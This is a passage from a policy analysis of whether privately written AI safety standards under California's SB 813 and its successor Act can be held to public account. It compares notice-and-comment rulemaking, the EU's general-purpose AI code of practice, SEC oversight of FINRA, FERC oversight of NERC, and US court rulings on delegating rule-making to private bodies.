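Public agencies have strong procedural legitimacy only if they have to consult the public and defend their decisions in court. A private verifier could also consult the public by posting a draft standard, inviting comments and revising the text, as many standards bodies already do. The legitimacy this added would depend on what the verifier had to do with the comments.

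### How notice-and-comment works

American federal agencies make most binding rules through notice-and-comment, under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The procedure has four steps:

1. The agency publishes a draft rule and the data behind it. Courts take this seriously. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, cite a case in which judges sent a wildlife permit back to the agency because the public had been unable to see one map.
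2. Anyone may send comments. A group that does not raise a point at this stage usually cannot raise it in court later.
3. The agency considers the comments, answers the significant ones and explains its final rule. If it wants to change the draft substantially, it may have to publish a new one and start again.
4. People whom the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike down a rule that is arbitrary or that ignores a serious objection.

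Suppose an agency proposed that an AI model should pass a biological weapons test only if a trial showed that the model was unlikely to double novices' success rate. A virologist might object that trial participants with four hours of training would get less help from the model than a determined terrorist would. The agency could keep its rule, but it would have to explain why the objection was wrong or unimportant. A verifier that published the same draft could thank the virologist and say nothing more, even if it had an excellent answer, because nobody could make it respond.

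The procedure's force therefore comes mostly from its last two steps, and the APA's history supports this. The law has always required agencies to consider comments, but Wagner and colleagues explain that people who could not sue had no way to enforce this duty. In the 1970s courts began to let public interest groups bring such cases, so more people could enforce the same duty.

Consultation without enforcement can still be useful. An outsider may spot a mistake that the verifier is glad to correct, and journalists and regulators can check the final standard against published comments. A legislature could also require verifiers to answer significant comments in writing, let dissatisfied commenters complain to the agency that designated the verifier, and allow courts to review the agency's decision. These requirements would reduce some of the speed that supporters of private standard-writing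 value.

Even the full procedure does not let the public choose the rule. A court asks whether the agency acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons, so an agency can reject every comment if its reasons are good enough. Comment makes the process fairer, but voters' control still comes from the officials they elect.

### What California's law requires

California has its own Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The state's Chamber of Commerce asked whether the standards of SB 813's proposed commission would have to go through it, and whether they would be advice, benchmarks that companies could not realistically ignore, or conditions for complying with other laws. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee suggested that Senator McNerney tie the adoption of standards to the APA. He accepted many other amendments in July, but the amended text did not mention the APA.

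That silence probably would not have exempted the commission from California's Administrative Procedure Act. The act covers standards of general application that a state agency adopts to carry out a law, and a later statute overrides it only by doing so expressly. The Chamber still had a point, because the commission could have argued that voluntary standards were only guidance, and the question might have ended up in court.

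The signed Act, as published on GovBuddy, does not mention the APA either. It requires the Government Operations Agency to report its working groups' findings to the legislature and publish its requirements and criteria for IVOs. The working groups must include engineers from AI companies and AI safety experts, but the agency need only consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations "as appropriate". The Act itself does not require the agency to publish a draft or answer comments.

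The state APA would probably add those duties for the agency's criteria, because they would apply to every organisation that wants to become an IVO. But an IVO is not a state agency, so the APA would not ordinarily cover the benchmarks and thresholds that it writes for itself. The difference looks like this:

| Step | The agency adopts criteria as a regulation | An IVO changes its own test |
|---|---|---|
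| Draft | The agency must publish it | The Act does not require publication |
| Comments | At least 45 days | No required period |
| Response | Written answers to objections and recommendations | None required |
| Outside review | The state's Office of Administrative Law, then the courts | The agency may suspend or end the designation |

The "identified" standards that can count in court fall between the two columns. BSA complained on 25 August that the bill did not specify whether identifying a standard requires a formal administrative process, and the signed Act does not specify this either. If the agency published a list of approved standards, a critic could argue that the list was a regulation and that the public had a right to comment on it. If designating an IVO were enough to identify the IVO's own methods, a standard could gain legal weight without any public comment.

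### Who comments, and with what effect

Putting private standards through the full public comment procedure would not guarantee a balanced debate. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied almost 1,700 comments on federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Wagner and colleagues describe the sample as forty rules that attracted little public attention, and report that businesses sent 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as their share of the comments rose.

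Wagner and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Marissa Golden that found less evidence of this. Agencies generally resisted major changes, and when they made changes, they tended to side with commenters who supported the draft. But Golden looked at only eight rules, so the larger study deserves more weight.

Wagner and colleagues studied ninety rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to limit toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat building and coke ovens. Industry sent 81% of the comments on an average rule, and public interest groups sent 4%. Industry commented on every rule, and public interest groups commented on fewer than half. EPA rejected about a third of the comments that asked for a weaker rule and more than half of those that asked for a stronger one. Of the significant changes it made after the comment period, 83% weakened the rule.

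The last figure does not prove that industry got its way against the public interest. Some companies may have pointed out real mistakes, and EPA may have made its drafts stricter than necessary because it expected to have to relax them. The researchers also could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. When two people classified the same material, their agreement was poor for some categories, especially changes that favoured public interest groups.

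Their evidence on what happened before EPA published a draft is more striking. Across ninety rules, the agency averaged 178 contacts per rule with outside groups at this stage. Industry accounted for 84 informal contacts, such as meetings, calls and letters, and another 86 written exchanges that began with formal requests for information. Public interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts. EPA had no legal duty to log these contacts, so the records may be incomplete, but former employees told the researchers that the agency did not log them selectively.

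One reason for this early activity is that courts may make an agency start again if its final rule departs too far from the draft. Agencies therefore try to settle the important questions before they publish anything. One corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page regulation, with technical data, and giving it to EPA before the agency had begun its own work. Yackee (2012) points out in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* that lobbyists may also try to keep a subject off the agenda. If they succeed, the public has no draft to comment on.

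If an IVO wrote a standard and an agency later put it out for comment, the standard would resemble that 300-page regulation. The IVO would already have chosen the dangers, the tests and the thresholds, probably after long conversations with the developers whose models it would examine. Commenters could ask for a different threshold, but they would find it harder to persuade the agency that the test measured the wrong thing. Publishing a log of the IVO's earlier meetings would at least let people see whose advice had shaped the draft.

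Lobbying continues after the comment period ends. Many federal rules go to the White House budget office for review. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 of them and found that a rule was more likely to change during this review when only business groups had lobbied. They found no such effect when only public interest groups had lobbied. About 70% of the air-pollution rules changed again after EPA issued the final version, and most of those revisions did not go through notice-and-comment.

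EPA issued 73% of the air-pollution rules under court-ordered deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe that public interest groups brought most or all of the lawsuits. The groups used the courts to make sure that rules existed, though they had little part in deciding what the rules required. More recent work by Maraam Dwidar, whom the Niskanen Center interviewed for *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A children's charity that objected to an AI standard might therefore do better with hospitals and insurers than alone.

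The power to sue complicates the use of public comment as a check. Murphy (2012), in *Role of Public Interest Organizations*, compares procedural rights to hammers that people can use to pound an agency. A company whose profits are at stake can pay for lawyers and scientists, so it will usually put more pressure on the agency. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* goes further and attributes both long delays and the bias towards industry to court enforcement itself.

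If that is right, court review gives comments their force, but it gives more to industry's. Abolishing it would be a poor remedy, because industry could still rely on its meetings and technical knowledge, while public interest groups would lose one of the few tools that have worked for them. Paying for independent experts to help these groups would address the imbalance more directly. This suggests that public comment on privately written AI standards can expose bad reasoning but cannot be the main protection against capture.

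### Mass and machine-written comments

Campaigns can produce thousands or even millions of comments, but whether these correct the imbalance depends on who organises them. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* distinguishes campaigns by groups that normally have little influence from those that powerful groups use to create a misleading impression of public support. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord finds that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress. Public interest coalitions run most of the mass campaigns, but members of Congress side disproportionately with business-led coalitions.

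Many public comments may be fake. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 federal proposal about internet access were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student on the other side used software to submit 7.7 million. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 machine-written comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the total. People Weiss tested could not reliably tell such comments from human ones, and language models have improved greatly since.

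Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments, not count votes, so a million copies of one objection need only one answer. But staff still have to find the new arguments among the copies, which is harder when machine-written comments each word the same point differently. A small IVO would have more trouble with this than a federal agency. AI could also help a small charity read a long technical draft and write a competent response, which would lower one of the barriers that kept such groups out of the air-pollution rulemakings.

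### Adopting a private text by citing it

An agency can turn a private standard into law through *incorporation by reference*. A regulation cites the standard by title and date and requires people to follow it, without reprinting the text. An agency could, for example, require developers to pass "version 3" of an IVO's test for biological weapons risk. The agency would normally have to put the proposed requirement through notice and comment, so the public could object to the IVO's choices before they became binding.

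Federal rules limit incorporation to the edition the agency cites. If the IVO loosened its test in version 4, version 3 would remain the law until the agency adopted the new one. This limit prevents a private body from changing the law by itself. That is a considerable advantage over California's Act, under which an IVO may be able to change its test and report the change later. The limit also means the legal standard can fall behind the technology.

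People can comment usefully only on a text they can read. Federal rules require material incorporated into regulations to be "reasonably available" to those it affects, but not necessarily free, and many standards bodies fund their work by selling copies. In 2013 ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had posted their standards online after governments incorporated them into law. They argued that free copies would destroy the income that pays for new standards, while Public.Resource.Org argued that people must be free to read and share the law.

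In 2023, a federal appeals court held in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that the non-profit's posting of standards incorporated into law, for non-commercial purposes, was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court was not persuaded that the posting had seriously harmed sales. It did not rule that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, and it did not order standards bodies to publish anything.

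The ruling would give limited help to someone who wanted to read an IVO's standard, because the non-profit already had copies to post, whereas an IVO might never release its full test. California's Act requires an applicant to show the agency its proposed benchmarks and methods, but does not require the applicant or the agency to publish them. The IVO's later annual reports need only summarise its standards, and the IVO may redact sensitive details. It is also unclear whether a standard that California merely "identified" would count as incorporated into law. A legislature could avoid the problem by refusing to give a standard any legal effect until the public can read it, with a narrow exception for dangerous details.

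### The European Union's code of practice

Outside experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice through a large public consultation. It explains how companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards are available.

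The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March and took written comments on each. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the AI Act.

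The process was open, but access to the chairs was unequal. The AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the chairs as well as to the general meetings. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that other participants had far less opportunity to speak. Those participants, they said, often had to submit questions online and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. The AI Office had a practical reason for the workshops, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. The EPA had a similar reason for talking to industry before drafting its air-pollution rules.

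The December draft required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The March draft moved this to a list of additional risks that they could consider, and members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act objected. The final code names four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which partly addresses the objection.

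This sequence does not show that the developers' workshops caused the change. Discrimination often results from how a customer uses a model, and other parts of the Act deal with uses such as hiring, so the chairs could have moved it for those reasons. But the Act did not require them to answer each significant objection, and it gave participants no specific right to challenge an inadequate answer in court. Outsiders could see what had changed by comparing the drafts, but they had little means of checking why.

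Developers also had leverage that other participants lacked, because they could refuse to sign. Meta did refuse, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission could still enforce the Act against developers that didn't sign, but the code would have failed if no major developer had signed it. An IVO would face the same pressure more directly, since a developer that disliked its draft could hire a different one.

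California's agency could ask for more than the EU did. As a condition of designation, it could require each IVO to publish its drafts, log its meetings with developers and answer significant comments in writing. It could suspend an IVO that failed to do so. Letting an ignored commenter sue the IVO itself would probably require another law.

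## Government approval of privately written rules: FINRA, NERC and constitutional limits

An IVO that published its drafts and answered every comment could still adopt whatever standard it liked, unless a government agency had to approve the standard first. The United States has required such approval for decades in finance and since the 2000s in electricity. In each field, a private body writes binding rules and a federal agency decides whether they take effect. Defenders of privately written AI standards can cite these examples to show that private drafting is compatible with public control, but the amount of control depends on what the agency can do with a rule it opposes.

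### How a FINRA rule becomes binding

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American firms that trade securities for customers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-based body that makes rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

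A rule normally starts with FINRA's staff and committees and then goes to its board, which includes industry and public members. FINRA often consults the public before going to the SEC. In *Regulatory Notice 18-23* (2018), for example, FINRA invited comments on its rules for admitting firms to membership and promised to post those comments online.

The formal stage begins when FINRA files the rule with the SEC. Rule 3240 restricts brokers from borrowing money from their customers or lending to them, because a customer may find it hard to refuse the person who manages her savings. In 2024 FINRA proposed to strengthen the general ban and narrow some of its exceptions. The SEC gives the main dates:

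1. FINRA filed the proposal on 2 January.
2. The SEC published it for comment on 22 January.
3. The comment period closed on 12 February, after 21 days.
4. The SEC approved the change later that year.

The SEC must approve a proposed FINRA rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Securities Exchange Act, and must otherwise reject it. The Act requires FINRA's rules to protect investors and the public interest, so the SEC has room to disagree with FINRA about policy. According to FINRA, the SEC generally has up to 240 days from publication to decide. If it misses the final deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. An understaffed agency could therefore let a weak rule through by failing to act.

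FINRA can revise a filing after reading the comments. FINRA's *Rulemaking Process* explains that the SEC may publish a large revision for another round of comment. Most changes are therefore negotiated. FINRA keeps control of the text, but it needs the SEC's consent.

A dispute over bond data shows what can happen when someone objects strongly to a proposed rule. In 2019 FINRA proposed to run a service that would publish basic facts about new corporate bonds, as one of the SEC's advisory committees had recommended. After receiving thirteen comment letters, the SEC (2019) opened proceedings to decide whether to reject the proposal. It eventually approved the service. Bloomberg, which sells similar data, sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had not properly answered Bloomberg's concerns about cost.

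Agency approval therefore gave commenters the right to make a public body explain itself in court, which they would not have had against FINRA alone. But the company that used this right was a large one protecting its own business, which fits the evidence that industry benefits more from court review than public interest groups do.

### Rules that take effect at once

Some FINRA rules take effect without SEC approval. The law lets FINRA's fees, interpretations of existing rules and administrative changes take effect when FINRA files them. The same applies to any change that FINRA designates as "non-controversial", which must not significantly affect the protection of investors or burden competition. Firms usually do not have to follow a non-controversial change for another 30 days. The SEC has 60 days to suspend any of these rules and open a full review.

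The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists a July 2024 rule change of this kind to BrokerCheck, the public database where investors can look up a broker's record. Its file number suggests that it was FINRA's tenth filing of the year. The change had already taken effect when it was published and the public was given 21 days to comment.

In June 2025 FINRA used the non-controversial route for a more serious change, which delayed certain expulsions and other FINRA actions (SEC, 2025). Few firms were likely to object because the change gave them more protection, but it also concerned expulsion, FINRA's most severe penalty.

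The fast route makes sense for correcting a wrong date or a broken cross-reference. But the private body makes the first decision about whether a change is controversial, so an IVO might describe a more lenient pass mark as a technical adjustment. A legislature that copied the fast route for AI could exclude from it any change that might turn a failing result into a pass.

### The SEC's power to rewrite

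The SEC can also add to, delete from or abolish FINRA's rules itself, through a rulemaking with public notice. FINRA therefore negotiates with an agency that could impose its own preferred rule.

An agency that can rewrite private rules may do so only for the purposes the legislature gave it. In 1988 the SEC used this power to stop stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck the rule down two years later because Congress had not authorized the SEC to regulate how companies govern themselves.

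The number of FINRA rules the SEC refuses does not show how much the SEC changes them, because FINRA can revise or withdraw a filing that SEC staff oppose before the SEC refuses it. A low count could mean that the SEC settles its objections early or that it approves whatever FINRA files. Electricity regulation provides more useful figures because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has to put its demands for changes into published orders.

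### NERC and the agency that may not write

The electricity industry's reliability standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005 Congress made the standards enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and the next year the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them. NERC is a private non-profit, and the companies that must follow a standard vote on it before NERC's board adopts it.

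FERC can do three things:

- approve a standard that it finds reasonable and in the public interest;
- send a standard back to NERC with its objections;
- order NERC to submit a standard, or a change to one, on a particular subject.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) may not write the standard itself, and it must by law give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. This design is defensible. A badly drafted rule could damage equipment or cause a blackout, and most of the people who understand the grid in detail work for the companies that run it. The grid also crosses the Canadian border, and Canadian authorities would have been less willing to adopt standards written by an American agency.

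FERC used its powers heavily at the start. In March 2007 it ruled on NERC's first 107 proposed standards. It approved 83 but ordered changes to 56 of those, about two-thirds, and left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. It rejected none outright, so a count of rejections would miss how much FERC intervened.

By 2010 FERC was concerned that regulated companies could block changes it had ordered to NERC's standards by voting them down, so it told NERC to fix its procedures. NERC then gave its board a way to submit a standard after a failed vote.

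### The substation attack

On the night of 16 April 2013, somebody cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and gunmen then fired on the substation from a distance. They disabled 17 large transformers and caused more than $15 million in damage. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout.

No mandatory standard followed for almost a year. In February 2014 the Wall Street Journal published a detailed account of the attack, in which a former FERC chairman called it the most significant act of domestic terrorism against the grid. Several senators then asked FERC to act. On 7 March FERC gave NERC 90 days to submit a standard on physical security.

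NERC produced its physical security standard for substations in 77 days. The standard requires owners to identify the substations whose loss could cause a cascading failure, assess the threats to them and adopt security plans. An outside party must check the list and review the plans. The standard does not prescribe walls, cameras or any other particular measure.

FERC approved the standard on 20 November 2014 but objected to the word "widespread". The standard covered substations whose loss could cause "widespread" instability, and FERC thought the undefined term might let owners leave out important sites. It could not delete the word on its own, so it ordered NERC to do so. FERC approved the corrected version in July 2015, almost eight months later.

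FERC reacted even faster to a later attack. On 3 December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without electricity. Twelve days later, FERC told NERC to study whether the standard was still adequate. In April 2023, NERC advised against widening the criteria that determine which substations the standard covers, but proposed clarifying how owners assess their risks. FERC could demand an answer within months, but NERC's judgement still influenced the next steps.

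### The Texas freezes

In February 2011 cold weather disabled power stations across Texas and the Southwest, and about 4.4 million customers lost electricity over three days. That August, staff from FERC and NERC published recommendations for protecting power stations, based on a joint investigation. NERC turned the advice for generators into a voluntary guideline. FERC could have ordered a mandatory standard, as it later did after Metcalf, but did not.

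Another freeze in January 2018 brought the southern grid close to failure. A second joint inquiry in July 2019 recommended a mandatory standard, and NERC began work on one. NERC had not finished the draft by February 2021, when a winter storm cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas and killed over 200.

NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards four months after the storm, and FERC approved them in August 2021. The standards required power stations to have a cold-weather plan, train staff and carry out inspections. In October 2022 NERC submitted a stricter standard that set temperatures at which power stations should be able to run. But owners could exempt a station by declaring that technical, commercial or operational constraints prevented the necessary work.

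FERC approved the stricter standard in February 2023 but considered the exemption too loose, since owners could largely decide what counted as a constraint. It told NERC to write objective criteria. FERC approved NERC's next version in June 2024 but again ordered changes. It approved the third version in September 2025.

| Event | First official call for a mandatory standard | NERC submits a standard | FERC approves it | Time from event to approval |
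|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf attack, April 2013 | March 2014 (FERC order) | May 2014 | November 2014 | 19 months |
| Texas freeze, February 2011 | July 2019 (joint inquiry) | June 2021 | August 2021 | 10½ years |
| Texas storm, February 2021, stricter standard | November 2021 (joint inquiry) | October 2022 | February 2023, with revisions until September 2025 | 2 years, or 4½ with the revisions |

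NERC can write a standard quickly when its regulator sets a deadline and the press and Congress are watching. The comparison is imperfect, because the physical-security standard covers a limited number of substations and lets their owners choose the protection, whereas protecting power stations from cold involves many more sites and disputes over who will pay. But cost cannot explain why the first cold-weather standards took ten years, since they mainly required plans, training and inspections.

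Texas also had an official warning in 2011, along with evidence of the damage. The most serious AI risks may come without comparable warning, and a model may be obsolete before a standard has gone through three versions. Agency approval makes private drafting fast only if the agency is willing to set deadlines before a disaster.

The dispute over exemptions resembles the problem of "acceptable" risk in SB 813. A power station's owner had a financial interest in how broadly the standard defined a "commercial" constraint, just as an AI developer has an interest in how a verifier defines "acceptable". FERC noticed the problem and could keep sending the definition back, but it took two and a half years to get a version it did not send back.

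### The private nondelegation doctrine

The US Constitution also bars the federal government from giving private bodies governmental power without supervision, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two Supreme Court cases about coal.

*Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) concerned a federal law that let the largest coal producers and their miners agree on wages and hours that would bind every producer in the district. A small mine could have had to pay wages chosen by its biggest rivals. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the rule-makers were private and might have interests opposed to those of the producers who had to obey. It held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

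Congress tried again, and the Court upheld the new scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. Because the producers were subordinate to the commission, the government still decided the prices.

A federal law that made every AI developer meet whatever safety standard the three largest companies agreed on would closely resemble the law in *Carter Coal*. If the companies could only propose the standard and an agency could change it, the law would resemble the one in *Sunshine Anthracite*. A law that let independent verifiers write the standard would fall between the two. Verifiers do not compete with the developers they assess, which removes part of the unfairness in *Carter Coal*, but they would still need supervision.

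In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how much the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must supervise a private company that helps run a fund for affordable telephone and internet services. The company estimates the fund's costs, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the amount that telephone companies must pay. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court answered that the figures could not take effect without the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given".

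This test does little to protect democratic control. An agency might satisfy the Constitution by approving every AI standard without reading it, even though private people would have made all the decisions. The case was also easier than one about AI safety would be. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget, and the Court described the company's work as arithmetic that involved no policy. Deciding how much help an AI model may give a novice with biological weapons is a policy decision. A court could therefore ask for closer supervision of an IVO, though the Court's general language does not clearly require it.

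### The horseracing cases

A dispute over horse racing tested an arrangement in which a government agency reviews private rules but cannot reject them on policy grounds. In 2020 Congress authorised a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Authority submitted its rules to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which published them for comment. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, and it could recommend changes but not make them.

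When the authority proposed rules about horseshoes, some commenters objected, and the FTC told them that it had no power to question the authority's policy. The public could comment and the FTC had to approve the rules, but nobody in government could decide whether they were a good idea.

In November 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Within weeks, Congress changed the law to give the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, borrowing wording from the law that gives the SEC power over FINRA.

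The amendment solved the problem. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) explained for the Fifth Circuit that the private authority could go on proposing the rules, because the original defect had been the agency's inability to second-guess them. TDN's *Supreme Court, Citing Precedent It Just Issued Friday, Remands Three HISA-Related Cases* (2025) reported that the Sixth and Eighth Circuits had also accepted the amended rulemaking system.

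Racehorse owners argued that the FTC's new power would come too late. The FTC could change only rules that the authority had already issued, they said, so a bad rule might bind people while the FTC prepared a replacement. The Fifth Circuit replied that the FTC could postpone a rule's starting date, and that if a bad rule did take effect before the FTC replaced it, somebody could sue then. An AI law could avoid the question by letting the agency edit a standard before it takes effect.

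The FTC could neither reject a horseracing rule on policy grounds nor rewrite it. FERC cannot rewrite NERC's standards either, but it can refuse one that it considers contrary to the public interest. NERC therefore does not have the defect that the Fifth Circuit found in 2022, and *Consumers' Research* suggests that a genuine power to refuse may be enough. The horseracing cases are strong authority against requiring an agency to accept a private body's policy choices, but they do not establish that every agency needs the power to rewrite rules.

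### Private bodies that also punish

FINRA and the horseracing authority write rules, but they also investigate and punish people, and courts have been more suspicious of this enforcement than of the rule-writing.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, FINRA was trying to expel a Utah brokerage firm through a fast procedure that could have destroyed the firm before the SEC looked at the case. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the firm was likely to win its argument that expulsion before SEC review violated the private nondelegation doctrine. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion, but let the rest of the proceeding continue. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect FINRA's power to write rules. FINRA's June 2025 change on delaying expulsions is consistent with the ruling.

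The Fifth Circuit went further in June 2026 and struck down the horseracing authority's power to enforce its rules, because the authority could open investigations, issue subpoenas, search property, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC could review a fine afterwards, but the penalty normally applied in the meantime. Duncan describes a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the authority fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it.

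The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. It reasoned that the government could review the authority's penalties and that the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to supervise investigations more closely, for example by making the authority ask permission before acting. The Fifth Circuit thought such a rule would rewrite the division of work that Congress had chosen.

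Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement, and so has the federal government, which wants it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The states' petition had been pending since May, according to the Supreme Court's docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). People are still filing new cases. *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions* (Minsky, 2026) reports that in October a trainer in Florida asked a court to cancel his penalties, partly because a private regulator had imposed them.

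As of late 2026, it is fairly settled that a private body may draft federal rules if an agency has the final decision. The law on enforcing those rules is not settled. In some parts of the country a private body may also punish people before the government reviews its decision, and in others it may not.

This matters for federal AI bills that would make large developers hire a licensed IVO. An IVO that only reported its findings to an agency would be constitutionally safe. If a developer needed an IVO's certificate to release a model, a refusal would work much like a penalty, and the IVO may have written the standard it applied. Letting the developer appeal to the agency before the refusal took effect would answer the particular objection in *Alpine*, but Congress might prefer to keep a dangerous model off the market during the appeal. It could do that by having the agency itself order the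 delay.

### The test applied to SB 813

The March 2025 version of SB 813 barred California's Attorney General from modifying an MRO's plan, a limit similar to the one the original horseracing law placed on the FTC. But unlike the FTC under that law, the Attorney General could refuse a plan on policy grounds, for failing to ensure "acceptable mitigation of risk".

In another respect, the Attorney General had less control than the FTC. The FTC reviewed each horseracing rule before it took effect, but an MRO could have put its standards into effect without the agency approval that *Consumers' Research* requires.

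| Arrangement | Agency reviews the rule before it takes effect | Agency can refuse on policy grounds | Agency can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC and FINRA | Usually, apart from filings that take effect at once | Yes, within the purposes of the Act | Yes |
| FERC and NERC | Yes | Yes | No, but it can order NERC to |
| FTC and horseracing authority, 2020 law | Yes | No | No |
| FTC and horseracing authority, since the 2022 amendment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
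| Attorney General and MRO, March 2025 bill | No, only the plan | Only when reviewing the plan | No |
| Government Operations Agency and IVO, signed Act | It sees the methods proposed in the application, but later changes may need no approval | By refusing to designate the IVO | The Act does not say |

A court might still have upheld the 2025 bill. The federal doctrine protects the separation of powers inside the federal government, so it does not control how California divides its own powers. States have their own rules on delegation, but they must also respect the right to due process, which was the basis of *Carter Coal*.

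The leading California case is *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), which concerned a proposal to tie firefighters' pay in the city of Alhambra to pay in Los Angeles. Opponents said Alhambra would be giving away its power to set wages. The California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a legislature may leave details to others if it settles the fundamental question itself and provides safeguards against abuse. Alhambra's voters would have settled the question by choosing parity, and the safeguard was that Los Angeles had a strong incentive not to overpay its own firefighters.

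SB 813 would have been harder to defend on both points. The 2025 bill left the MRO to decide most of the fundamental question of how much risk is acceptable. An MRO would also have lacked Los Angeles's built-in restraint, because its clients would have liked a lenient standard. The state's best argument would have been that the Attorney General's review and power of revocation were sufficient safeguards.

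Texas has a more demanding test. In 1997 its supreme court struck down part of a scheme under which a foundation run by cotton growers could charge other growers to fund the killing of boll weevils, an insect pest. The court listed eight questions to ask about a private body with public power. Four of them are whether government can meaningfully review its decisions, whether the people it affects have a voice in them, whether it applies rules to individuals as well as making them, and whether it has a financial interest that conflicts with its duties. An MRO would have done badly on most of these four, though well on another question, about special expertise.

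Because certification under SB 813 was voluntary, a developer who sought it could hardly have complained that the standard was private. That argument would not have worked against an injured person's family, who had not chosen certification but could have lost their claim because of it. The legislature could still have argued that it was entitled to change the law on injuries and had merely made certification a condition of that change. The outcome of such a case would have been uncertain.

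The signed Act carries much less constitutional risk because a judge or jury still decides how much an audit counts. But passing the constitutional test does not show that California controls its IVOs' standards, just as the FCC's freely given approval does not show that it checked the arithmetic.

### What makes approval a real check

An agency needs the power to modify a standard as well as refuse it, so that it can change one number without rejecting the rest. If it can only accept or refuse, as the Attorney General can with an MRO's plan, it must accept the bad parts to keep the good ones. FERC cannot edit a standard itself, and it took almost eight months to have a single word removed from the standard that followed the Metcalf attack.

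Some engineers would object that officials who can edit a standard they do not understand may spoil it. The danger is real, and it was part of the reason Congress did not let FERC write standards itself. The SEC's powers suggest a reasonable compromise in which the agency can make changes through a public procedure, giving reasons that a court can review.

The power is of little use without staff who can tell when to use it. FERC's staff took part in the inquiries into the Texas freezes, and FERC could see that an exemption for "commercial" constraints might leave the rule with little effect. Staff who had only checked that NERC followed its procedures would probably have missed this problem. For AI, an agency would need specialists who could rerun some of an IVO's tests and notice, for instance, that its trial of novices was too small to detect a dangerous effect.

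The agency also needs somebody else who could write the standard. The SEC can write a rule itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause or withdraw FINRA's recognition. The FTC can now rewrite horseracing rules, but the law names only one private authority, which the FTC cannot replace. FERC can in principle take away NERC's role, but this would be so disruptive that the threat is not very believable. An agency with no alternative will tend to approve what it gets, particularly if companies cannot operate without an approved standard.

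The 2025 version of SB 813 was weak on this point because the Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO and might have had only one serious applicant. California's agency is freer because it could reject every applicant without blocking any model's release. It would have less freedom if developers came to need an IVO's audit, and without the commission in the June 2026 version, the state would have no public body to write the rules instead.

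## European harmonised standards for the AI Act

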